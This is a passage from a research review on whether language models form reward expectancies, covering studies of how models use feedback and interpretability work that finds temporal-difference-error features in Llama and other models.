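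### Exact reports of what is wrong

Even a critique based on the right answer can be vague. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided this problem by using writing tasks that a program can check completely. Some required an exact number of words and certain phrases. Others required particular words in particular positions, or a set number of sentences with limits on their words or length. After each draft, the program reported everything that was still wrong. For example, if a draft had 112 words and the target was 100, the feedback would include both numbers and an instruction to cut 12 words. Models could revise up to eight times.

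The 19 models differed enormously. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which some draft met every requirement, for six of them.

| Model | Exact length | Required words and positions | Sentence count and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
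| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

The study concludes that exact feedback doesn't make revision reliable. This holds for most of the models, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost never failed. The percentages include first drafts that were already right, so they don't measure uptake alone. A better test gave two models the same first drafts, written by Qwen3 14B. Llama 3.1 8B met the length requirement in 84.6% of tasks, and Qwen3 14B in only 15.8%. Worse first drafts therefore can't explain all of the weaker results.

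The feedback in this experiment is an instruction, like a Reflexion note, and a model only has to count words and edit. Failure therefore shows a limit in how well the model follows instructions. One Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged when the program asked for anything from 10 words fewer to 20 words more. Some of what *Feedback Friction* classes as resistance could be the same kind of failure to carry out a clear instruction.

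Models may also have failed partly because they copied their earlier drafts. In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model at some point returned an earlier draft word for word. To test whether having the old drafts in the context caused this, the researchers took runs that had begun to repeat and deleted all but the current draft and report. Llama 3.1 8B then stopped repeating itself on its next revision 42 percentage points more often, and GLM-4 9B 49 percentage points more often.

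This is direct evidence that a model's own past attempts can hold it back, at least in those two models. With other models and tasks, deleting the history changed the escape rate by −61 to +36 points, so old drafts sometimes helped. Escaping also rarely led to success, since a model that stops copying still has to find the right edit. Even with the history removed, Llama finished only 21.7% of these tasks and GLM 8.3%.

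### Feedback from users

Results are better when the feedback includes the correction. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and planted an error in each. One error removed the condition from a database command, so the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment on how to fix the error.

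Gemini fixed 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it. Qwen rose from 42.7% to 77.9%, a gain of 35 points, although another table in the study gives 32. With comments taken from real conversations, the share of resolved problems rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These last figures are less reliable because a language model classified each problem as resolved or not, and on the real conversations its labels agreed with a human annotator's only slightly better than chance.

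These gains are consistent with *Feedback Friction*. When a user points out the missing condition, the model only has to add it. The critiques in *Feedback Friction* withheld the answer, so the model still had to work it out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also defined success as addressing the user's advice, so their metric comes close to directly measuring how well the model follows instructions.

The study is also relevant to loops in which a language model supplies the reward. The researchers took cases where Gemini had fixed the planted error only with the user's help, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the revisions made with and without that help. It preferred the corrected revision in only 54.6% of cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that models have trouble recognising improvements they couldn't have made alone. If so, a model that scores its own attempts would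 often fail to reward the most useful ones.

### Warnings that make an agent worse

Models can also take up too much feedback. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps so far whether the agent would fail its task. When the critic compared a failed run with a successful one, it rated the failed run as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, a program either added a warning to the agent's context or undid the agent's last action and let it try again.

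On HotPotQA questions, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to about 38% at best. GLM-4.7 lost between zero and four percentage points, and Qwen3-8B lost between two and seven. On ALFWorld, where the agents usually failed, warnings raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

The researchers explain the difference with a simple formula. If p is the share of tasks the agent fails without interference, r the share of those failures that interference repairs, and d the share of successes that it ruins, then success changes by

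pr − (1 − p)d.

In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed about 89% of the time without interference (p). Interference repaired about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d), which gives a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points in the success rate. It helped overall only because so few runs would have succeeded without it. With the same r and d, it would lower the success rate whenever the agent failed fewer than 82% of its tasks.

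The word "accurate" in the title needs qualifying. A ruined run is one that succeeded without intervention, so the critic's alarm was probably false. On HotPotQA, all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give a correct answer. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by four to eight points. The correct warnings therefore probably helped a little, but the false alarms, though fewer, did much more harm.

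An agent that drops a correct answer after one false alarm acts as if the warning were an order. GPT-3.5 similarly gave up correct answers when asked to review them. But part of the harm came from the interruption itself. For Qwen3-8B, undoing steps at random as often as the critic did reduced success to 49%, compared with 51% when the critic chose the steps. The warnings are also poor evidence for or against reward expectancy, because the critic made the prediction and the agent had no record of how reliable the critic was.

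### A bare mark compared with a critique

Three of these studies gave the same model both a bare mark and a fuller comment on the same kind of task. The table shows the success rates as percentages.

| Study, task and model | Bare mark | Fuller comment | Who wrote the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feedback Friction*, AIME, Llama 4 Maverick | 46.7 | 73.3 | A model that saw the solution |
| *Feedback Friction*, GPQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 85.9 | 96.5 | A model that saw the solution |
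| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7 | 95.6 | The model that planted the error |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 59.5 | 80.8 | The model that planted the error |
| Vasudev and colleagues, HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B | 49.7 | 54.0 | The agent's own model |
| Vasudev and colleagues, HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 36.7 | 24.7 | The agent's own model |

The comments helped in every case where their writer knew the answer. When the agent's own model wrote them after a generic warning of failure, they helped one agent slightly and made the other much worse. A comment's value evidently depends on what it adds to the mark, not on its length alone.

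GPQA questions have four options, so a model can identify the right one after being told that three different options are wrong. With only a right-or-wrong mark, Maverick still had 14% of the questions wrong after ten rounds. It needed a critique to solve problems that it could have solved by remembering which options had failed, so the critique can't have helped on those problems by supplying missing information.

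Don-Yehiya and colleagues came closest to separating reward from instruction by giving models feedback at three levels of detail. Compared with no feedback, telling Qwen3-8B only that its answer was wrong raised success by 10 points. Telling it what was wrong raised success by 17 points, and telling it how to fix the problem raised success by 32, so nearly half of the full gain depended on explaining the fix. The corresponding gains for Gemini were 3, 6 and 9 points. In both models, about a third of the full gain came from saying only that the answer was wrong. This part most resembles learning from reward, but marking a single answer wrong can also work as an instruction to change it.

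## Do models hold an internal estimate of the reward to come?

Rules fitted only to a model's choices can't show how the model makes them, so some researchers have looked for an estimate of reward in the model's internal activity. The best evidence comes from Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024. While it played a small game, part of its activity rose and fell with the prediction errors of a simple learning program, and it played worse when researchers switched that part off. Later work on other models suggests that such an estimate can be present but have little influence on what the model does.

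### Probes, sparse autoencoders and lesions

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of blocks adjusts in sequence. In Llama 3 70B, the list has 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 blocks. If the model estimates the reward an option will give, the estimate must be somewhere in these numbers, but it is probably spread over many of them and mixed with other information.

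A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that predicts some quantity from a model's activations. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known answers, then test the formula on new examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a set of patterns, called features, with a penalty for using many features at once. Researchers don't tell it what to look for, and they compare the features with a quantity of interest, such as a prediction error, only after training. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that the rebuilt activations always lose something, and that even a perfect reconstruction would not determine a unique set of features. A feature that resembles a prediction error may therefore be just one of several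 ways to describe the same activity.

Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's behaviour by setting it to zero while the model runs. They call this a lesion, after the study of brain damage. If the behaviour changes in the expected way, and setting a comparable feature to zero does not have the same effect, the feature probably contributes to the behaviour.

### The temporal-difference error

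The Rescorla-Wagner rule compares the reward for a choice with the reward the learner expected for it. This works in a bandit task but not when a choice pays off only later. The temporal-difference error therefore also counts the value of the situation to which the choice leads:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. The reward just received is r, the new situation is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In Q-learning, the learner adds a fraction of δ to Q(s, a). With γ = 0, this update becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

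Suppose going left earns no points but leads to a place with an option that the learner values at 8 points. The learner has so far valued going left at only 3. With γ = 0.99, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 8 − 3 = 4.92. It is positive, even though the move earned nothing, because the learner is now in a better position than it expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of going left rises from 3 to 3.49. If the learner then takes the 8-point option, receives 8 points and the game ends, the second error is 8 − 8 = 0. If the option had given only 2 points, the second error would have been 2 − 8 = −6.

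### Llama's choices in a two-step game

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama a game of this kind. Llama first chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange but earned no points. It then chose left or right again and received points that depended on both choices. Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes, and a program made random choices in the first seven so that Llama would see a variety of results.

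Llama 3 70B scored well above chance and often found the best pair of moves. Copying the random opening episodes would not have raised its score, so it must have used the points. The smaller Llama 3 8B scored at about chance.

Demircan and colleagues then fitted three rules to the larger model's choices and measured each fit by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, a rule based only on immediate reward scored 2,864, and a rule that repeats the most common past choice in each situation scored 5,745.

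The score for repetition is worse than chance. Random guessing would score about 3,200 on the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, or about 4,200 if the random opening choices are included. A fitted repetition rule should never do worse than that, because setting its β to zero makes it guess at random. Demircan and colleagues apparently didn't allow this, so the poor score is weak evidence about how well a reasonable repetition rule would have done. They suggest that future work add a tendency to repeat choices to Q-learning.

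The comparison with immediate reward is fairer, but the difference is small. The first move is never rewarded, so the immediate-reward rule gives left and right a probability of 50% each there. If the whole difference of 135 comes from Llama's 2,300 first moves, Q-learning gave each of those moves a probability of about 53% on average. The difference was consistent enough across runs to be statistically significant (p = 0.001). Llama's first moves therefore seem to have depended on later rewards, but Q-learning predicted them poorly.

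In a later version of the study, published in 2025, Demircan and colleagues tested a stronger alternative to Q-learning. This look-up rule finds the episode with the highest reward so far and favours whatever the player did in the same situation in that episode. It responds to rewards but doesn't build up values step by step. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than this rule too.

### A feature that follows the prediction error

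Demircan and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks, using activations from just before each choice. Some of these came from games in which the points or the routes changed halfway through. They found features that tracked the values in Q-learning, and one in block 34 that had a correlation of 0.58 with Q-learning's temporal-difference error, which means the error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation.

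The feature's activation jumped when a move led to an unexpected place or earned an unexpected number of points. This resembles Tinklepaugh's experiment, in which monkeys expecting banana found lettuce, but here the researchers could look for the reaction inside the model rather than in its behaviour.

But the activations of a model trained to predict text may also reflect surprise whenever a line breaks an earlier pattern, whatever the numbers mean. Surprise is high whether a reward is better or worse than expected, while a prediction error is positive when the reward is better and negative when it is worse. In this game, Demircan and colleagues compared the feature with the errors of Q-learning and the immediate-reward rule, but not with surprise. They also averaged the Q-learning error over the last four moves, partly because this average matched Llama's activations well, so the correlation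 is likely to be somewhat too high.

The lesion provides stronger evidence than the correlation. When Demircan and colleagues set the feature to zero, Llama earned significantly fewer points and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. When they instead multiplied the feature by −10, the features in later blocks matched Q-learning's values and errors less closely. This suggests that later blocks use the information in the feature, although such a large change could also disrupt unrelated processes.

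As a control, they switched off the feature in the same block that had the lowest correlation with the error, and Llama's choices remained just as consistent with Q-learning. This makes it unlikely that the damage came simply from replacing Llama's activations with imperfect copies. But a feature unrelated to the error may also be rarely active, in which case removing it would change little. An equally active feature would have been a better control.

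The lesion also removed the feature for the error, not the features for the values. In Q-learning, an agent chooses actions based on their values and uses the error only to correct those values. A researcher could test the values directly by raising the feature for the value of going left and checking whether Llama goes left more often.

### Predicting another agent's moves

In a second task, Demircan and colleagues gave Llama a description of a traveller moving through a grid of 25 squares. The traveller lost a point for every step until it reached a goal, which earned it one point and ended the episode. The moves came from Q-learning programs that were still learning the route, and the researchers measured the probability Llama assigned to each program's next move.

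Llama's predictions improved as the record grew, and they were better with the true rewards than when each reward was randomly +1 or −1, although the moves were identical. Its features were also a closer match for the values of the program that produced the moves than for those of a program trained on the random rewards. Llama's predictions became significantly worse when four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the prediction error were set to zero, while control lesions changed them very little.

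Rewards affected Llama's predictions, but probably much less than the moves did. Removing the rewards made no difference early on, and later lowered the probability Llama gave to the right move by no more than about seven percentage points. Reversing the sign of every reward had an even smaller effect. If Llama had used the rewards to work out which moves were valuable, the reversal should have made the goal look like a place to avoid. The smaller effect suggests that Llama used the goal's reward partly as a landmark, since that number still differed from all the others after the reversal.

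In the original grid, the traveller always started from the same square, so a model could predict many moves by copying an earlier route. The 2025 version therefore includes a 49-square grid with random starting points. The look-up rule fell to about chance there, while Llama still predicted the moves, including those in squares that the traveller had previously reached only from elsewhere. This is good evidence against copying whole routes, but Llama could have made these predictions without holding a value for every move. The prompt gives the traveller's coordinates, so Llama could have inferred the goal's location and predicted a step towards it. In an open grid, distance to the goal is closely related to Q-learning values, so features that track distance would correlate with those values too.

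An estimate of where the reward is would still resemble Tolman's idea that a rat expects food at a particular place. But the moves and rewards in this task belonged to the traveller in the text. Someone watching a gambler may follow the gambler's hopes without expecting to win anything. Llama was in a similar position because it only predicted the program's next move, and its predictions did not affect the rewards that followed.

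In the two-step game, Llama's own choices determined the rewards. But the prompt began with the statement that Llama was an optimal reinforcement learning agent, so Llama may have made its choices by continuing the text as such an agent would.

### Prediction errors without rewards

Demircan and colleagues also found activity resembling temporal-difference errors in a task with no rewards. Llama read a sequence of common words, such as "cake" and "horse", and predicted the next one. The words stood for 15 places in a hidden network, and the sequence followed a random walk between neighbouring places.

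A learner can use temporal-difference errors here to estimate how often it will soon visit each place, treating visits as rewards. Llama's features correlated with these errors at up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for plain surprise at the next word. Switching off one such feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3%, close to the best possible score of 25%, to 18.9%.

This result strengthens the case that Llama's activity resembles temporal-difference learning, because plain surprise matched the activity much less closely. But it weakens the case that the activity is specifically about reward, since a prediction error can concern any future event, and anticipating many kinds of events helps a model predict text. It is also unclear whether Llama uses the same internal signal in all three tasks, because each task had its own sparse autoencoders.

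### How a frozen model could compute the error

Although a frozen model can reread its past rewards, it could still correct values step by step while processing the text. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their result that, with suitable fixed weights, passing a record through a simplified transformer's layers has the same effect as repeating the correction

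w ← w + Σᵢ (Rᵢ₊₁ + γ w·φᵢ₊₁ − w·φᵢ)φᵢ.

Here φᵢ is a numerical description of the situation at step i, Rᵢ₊₁ is the reward that followed, and w·φᵢ is the estimated value of the situation. The expression in brackets is a temporal-difference error, used here to estimate the value of situations rather than to choose actions. Each layer adds up the corrections from the whole record, and the next layer repeats the process with the improved estimate, without any change to the network's stored weights.

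This shows that a frozen network can learn from prediction errors, but not that Llama does so in the same way. Wang and colleagues studied networks trained on reinforcement-learning problems, whereas Llama learned mainly from ordinary text. Those networks make corrections from layer to layer within one reading of the input, while the feature in Llama matched errors from one move of the game to the next. Demircan and colleagues didn't trace which parts of Llama produce the feature.

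They repeated most of their analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, two other models from 2024. Both had features that matched values and prediction errors about as well as Llama's, and the results for the grid and the word sequences were also similar. But both models played the two-step game worse than Llama did, so having such features is not enough to make a model learn well, and the features may partly reflect that the model has read the rewards. The published replications leave out the lesions, so the evidence that such a feature affects behaviour comes only from Llama. No equivalent study of a newer model seems to have appeared.

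### Values that models don't act on

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for values in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025. The models had to reach a goal on a grid of 25 squares, some blocked. They saw only the squares next to them, but the prompt included the goal's position and a map of everything they had seen. The models often went back and forth between the same squares, and Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on only 13% of maps.

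Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move by the shortest remaining route to the goal on the known map, treating unseen squares as free. They trained a probe to predict the values of all four moves from the model's activations just before it answered. The table shows how often the probe and the model identified the best move, as a percentage of all situations tested.

| Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
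|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

In 34% to 58% of situations, the model chose a worse move even though the probe could read the best one from its activations. These situations account for at least 95% of each model's mistakes. The pattern resembles the knowing-doing gap in Gemma 2, which calculated the right bandit arm in writing and then often chose another.

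However, the probe may have computed the values itself instead of reading them from the model. Luo and colleagues trained it on 1,200 maps with the correct values, so it may have learned to combine information about the goal and nearby obstacles that the model never combined. They show that the probe measures more than straight-line distance, since it also ranks moves correctly when an obstacle forces a detour. Training the same simple probe directly on the map would be a further check. If that probe did equally well, the original probe's success would not show that the model had computed any values.

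When Luo and colleagues changed the activations along the directions the probe reads, the models' choices changed little and inconsistently. The values in the form the probe reads therefore influence choice weakly, if at all.

Another way of changing the activations worked better. They compared the activations for pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked, and learned how the activations shift when the values of the moves change. Adding shifts that favoured the move selected by the probe raised the success rate from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B, on 100 maps each. But these shifts may also contain information about the obstacle, which could affect the model's choice without any estimate of value. The probe also selected the move to favour, so the gain doesn't show that the models could have used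 the values without help.

Even if the models computed these values, they didn't learn them from rewards, because the prompt contains a map and a goal but no history of rewards. A model could therefore rank the moves correctly on its first try. To learn an expectancy from reward, a model would need a version of the task that hides the goal and indicates its location only through points.

Luo and colleagues came closer to measuring expected reward in WebShop, the simulated online shop. They estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging its final scores. A probe ranked pairs of products correctly about 80% of the time. In 40% to 44% of situations, the probe favoured the better product when the model did not, while the reverse happened in 8% to 13%. But the score comes only after the purchase, so the model had received no reward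 when it made its choice. The probe could have ranked the products largely by how well each matched the shopping request.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer to predict whether a model would solve a problem. This result has a similar limitation, since it concerns the model's chance of success on the problem, not rewards in its context. They also describe their evidence that these activations have a causal effect as preliminary.

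### Checking the results against the definition

The table compares each study with the four parts of the definition of reward expectancy. The studies differ most on where the estimate comes from and whether the model acts on it.

| Study and task | Formed from past rewards? | Anticipates reward? | Open to contradiction? | Guides choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues, two-step game | Yes | Yes, up to two moves ahead | Probably, since a feature reacts to changed rewards | Probably, but the lesion removed the error, not the values |
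| Demircan and colleagues, grid | Partly | Yes, for the traveller in the text | Probably | It guides predictions of the traveller's moves |
| Luo and colleagues, grid | No, from a map and a goal | Only as distance to the goal | By new obstacles, not by rewards | Weakly at most |
| Luo and colleagues, WebShop | No, from the request and the products | Yes, as the final score | Not tested | Weakly at most |

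Only the two-step game comes close to meeting all four conditions, and its weakest point is the link between the values and the choices. A direct test could use an ordinary bandit with meaningless names for the arms. Researchers would first find the activity that tracks the estimated value of arm B, and check that it changes when they swap the rewards between arms in the record. They would then increase that activity without changing the text. If the activity represents expected reward, the model should choose B more often, and a reward of 0 from B should produce a larger negative prediction error than it would without the increase.

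The best behavioural evidence and the best internal evidence come from different models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded clearly to true rewards in the reward ablations, which makes them among the most interesting models to test, but only their developers can read or alter their activations. The published lesions come from an open model from 2024 that nobody has put through the same ablations.

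## Could a model that only imitates a learner still have a reward expectancy?

The prompt for the two-step game described Llama as an optimal reinforcement learning agent, so Llama may have just continued the text as such an agent would. That would be imitation, but it wouldn't rule out a reward expectancy. To continue a learner's record correctly, a model has to predict the learner's next choice, and one way to do this is to estimate the reward from each option. Researchers have trained networks only to make such predictions, and the networks then learned from reward in new tasks.

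### Networks trained to predict a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran standard reinforcement-learning programs on many tasks and saved the full history of each program as it improved. They then trained a transformer to predict the program's next action from the observations, actions and rewards before it. This training only penalised wrong predictions and gave the transformer no rewards of its own.

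The programs kept improving, so a network that predicted no change from one attempt to the next would always be slightly wrong. To predict well, it had to infer from the rewards how the program would change its behaviour.

After training, Laskin and colleagues fixed the weights and gave the transformer new tasks with an empty context, which it filled with its own actions and rewards. In one task, the player had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a grid of 81 squares. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door, but the transformer still learned to play almost perfectly. In a ten-armed bandit, the good arms were nearly always odd-numbered during training and even-numbered in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had learned to predict, so it wasn't just choosing the arms that had been good in training.

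Laskin and colleagues also trained a second network in the same way but only on the attempts of experts, which show no learning. In most tasks, this network did not learn from its rewards. When they started both networks with the record of a mediocre player, the expert-trained network stayed at about that player's level, while the first network improved until it was nearly perfect. This is strong evidence that imitation and learning from reward are compatible, because a network can imitate a way of learning as well as particular choices. A transformer trained on every tenth episode of a program's history even learned faster than the program had, although *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports that learning becomes unstable when the histories are too sparse.

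In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained what they call a decision-pretrained transformer to predict the best action instead of a learner's next action. Each training example contained a record of plays, which could be random, and the correct answer, such as the arm with the highest true average reward. The training did not require the network to explore, yet in new five-armed games it explored as effectively as UCB and Thompson sampling.

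The network explored because it outputs the probability that each arm is the best. If these probabilities are 60% for B, 30% for A and 10% for the rest, and the network chooses at random in these proportions, it will still try A 30% of the time. As the evidence grows, the probabilities concentrate on one arm and the exploring stops. Thompson sampling also picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Lee and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent under certain assumptions, including that the network has learned its training data perfectly.

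Neither result shows that the networks predicted rewards. UCB calculates each arm's average reward, and a network that predicts UCB's choices could do the same, but it could also use any other calculation that leads to the same choices. The decision-pretrained transformer only has to identify the arm that is probably best, so its output could be the same whether the top two arms yield 9 and 8 points or 0.9 and 0.8.

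### Learning from reward without ordinary values

Fang and Rajan (*From Memories to Maps*, 2025) examined how such a network solves its tasks. They used Lee and colleagues' method to train a small transformer on grids of 25 squares and on branching mazes. The network received the record of an explorer wandering through a new environment, including any rewards it found, and had to choose the best move from a given position. In the grid, the network usually needed only one reward in the record to play nearly perfectly. Q-learning did worse with the same record.

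Fang and Rajan used a probe to read the value of each square in the grid from the network's activations, but the probe was more accurate when they defined value by straight-line distance to the goal than when they used the moves the player could make. This suggests that the network held a map rather than a set of values. In the mazes, the probe could read values only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide a player through the maze.

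The network didn't plan its route step by step either, since it still chose correctly without access to the record of the squares in between. In the grid, it apparently located itself and the goal, worked out the angle between them and moved in that direction. In the mazes, it marked the remembered steps that lay on the path from the entrance to the reward. It followed the marks if it was on that path, and otherwise went back towards the entrance. This works well because the test maze requires a left or right turn at only six of its 127 positions.

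The grid network also came close to passing Tolman's test. After seeing only a roundabout route to the reward, it took a shorter one in over 60% of trials, compared with 2% for random moves. The shorter route often went through squares that weren't in the record. By Tolman's definition, the network expected a reward at a particular place. The stored location also fits the broader definition of reward expectancy quite well, because it comes from a past reward, guides the network's choices and would be wrong if the reward had moved. So a model without the values of Q-learning can still have another kind of reward expectancy.

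### From records of rewards to ordinary text

Language models learn mostly from text that isn't a list of actions and rewards. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that ordinary documents can still teach a model to learn in context. Every document has some hidden theme or format, which they call its concept, and a model has to infer it to predict the next words. If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model infers that the concept is biography and that a nationality comes next. In their account, the model weighs every concept by how well it fits the prompt:

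p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts (an integral if they vary continuously).

The same reasoning extends to a bandit with two arms. Suppose half the players in the training text are learners, who choose the better arm 90% of the time, and half are random players, who choose it 50% of the time. If the player in a new record chose the better arm in nine out of ten rounds, that record is about 40 times as probable for a learner as for a random player. The model should then assign a probability of about 98% to the player being a learner, and 89% to the player choosing the better arm in the next round. To do this, it also has to identify the better arm, so it needs some estimate based on the rewards.

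If the player chose the better arm in only five of the ten rounds, a model that only imitates should treat the player's choices as random and continue them that way. It would then play badly even if it had estimated correctly which arm was better, so its poor choices are weak evidence that it has no estimate of the rewards.

Xie and colleagues proved their result for documents produced by a simple random process and assumed that the model had learned this process perfectly. Their experiments used small networks and artificial data. Real language models probably don't follow the formula exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learning requires when the order of the observations doesn't matter. Roughly, a model's forecast should stay the same on average when it adds its own simulated observations to the record.

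These experiments don't show what a model learns from ordinary text. Laskin and colleagues trained their transformer on thousands of histories in which a reward followed every action, and their comparison with experts showed that records without learning were not enough. Ordinary text includes game logs, laboratory notes and stories of trial and error, but it is unclear whether these are common or detailed enough to have the same effect. Lee and colleagues also left open what their results mean for existing language models. Current models usually receive further training with rewards, which may teach them ways of learning that they didn't get from imitating text.

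### Whose expectancy would it be?

Even if a language model estimates rewards while it continues a learner's record, people can disagree about whether the model itself expects anything. One view is that any state that plays the role of a reward expectancy is one, even if the model acquired it through imitation. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, takes this approach to pleasure and displeasure, and defines a functional state as one that plays the same causal role whether or not anyone consciously experiences it. Laskin and colleagues' transformer supports this view, because it was trained only to imitate but later learned from rewards that followed its own actions.

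But a functional role is hard to identify in practice. Williams reviews three studies of emotion-like states in language models and argues that preferences, judgements of value or beliefs about someone else's feelings could explain much of the evidence. In one of these studies, Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same internal patterns for the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in stories. If expectations work similarly, a pattern that tracks expected reward may only indicate that someone in the text expects a reward. Researchers would also have to show that the pattern guides the model's own choices.

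In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) attribute beliefs and goals at most to the characters a model plays. They are writing about models that have not been trained with rewards. Their best example is the game of 20 questions, in which the model claims to be thinking of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. On this view, a model told that it is an optimal agent only portrays an agent's expectations, just as it could portray those of a gambler who never learns.

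This argument works better for secret objects and feelings than for estimates of reward. Many objects can fit the same 20 answers, but if a machine has paid out on 70 of 100 visits, any sensible estimate of its payout rate will be near 70%. An actor can portray pain without being in pain, but an actor who plays a card counter and wins at a real casino has to actually count the cards. Shanahan and colleagues concede that when a model's role-play affects the world, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

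An experiment could test whether a model playing a character keeps its own estimate of reward, separate from the character's. The record would show that machine A pays more, and the prompt would ask the model to play a gambler who is convinced that B is lucky. If the gambler's expectancy is the only one, the model's internal estimate should favour B. If the model also keeps its own, researchers should be able to find a second estimate that favours A and guides the model's choices once the role ends.

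A more sceptical view is that the model only predicts text, and that neither it nor the character has any expectancy. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) tested this explanation in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, using an earlier study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a trauma, and lower again after a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers what a person who had read these texts would score. All three correctly predicted the direction and approximate size of both changes. GPT-4 may therefore have given the answers that published writing about people makes likely, without any state like anxiety. Likewise, a model that abandons a losing slot machine might only be predicting what a person in a familiar story would do.

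However, "text prediction" describes what a model was trained to do, not how it does it. A model can't learn from published writing which of two newly invented machines has paid more in the current game, so it has to get this from the record. Schulz and Scheuber also accept that a correct forecast by other models doesn't show that the process is absent, because those models may share it. This limitation is especially serious in a bandit task, where a second model may have to estimate the same rewards to forecast the first one's choice.

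### Tests in which the explanations differ

Two explanations of an animal's behaviour can both remain plausible for a long time if no experiment separates them. Schulz and Scheuber describe how dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, researchers thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. But passivity could also be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals suppress once they learn that they have control. Both explanations fit the observed behaviour until researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending their shocks. The rats later became as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the second explanation.

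The table gives four tests of this kind for language models. The last column describes a model that follows familiar patterns in text without calculating anything from the rewards.

| Test | Model estimates each option | Model copies past choices | Model follows familiar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores are better | Picks the lowest average | Picks the commonest or latest option | Picks high numbers, as in most games |
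| Options have meaningless names | Still learns | Still copies | Has nothing to go on |
| Forecast before the outcome | Forecast fits the record and the choice | Forecast has no link to the choice | Gives a typical figure |
| Value feature switched off | Choices stop following rewards | No change | No change |

In the first test, unlike the flipped-reward experiments, the scores remain true and only their meaning changes. A model could pass it by reading the instruction, averaging the scores and picking the lowest. Leaving the scores unlabelled is less informative. Food is rewarding to a rat without a label, but a model has no basis for choosing high numbers unless the text indicates that they are good. If it chooses them anyway, it may only be following the convention that higher scores are better.

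Researchers have often used meaningless names, such as the random letters for slot machines and the arbitrary labels in the classification experiments. These names don't prevent copying, so experiments also need a record in which the most common option isn't the best.

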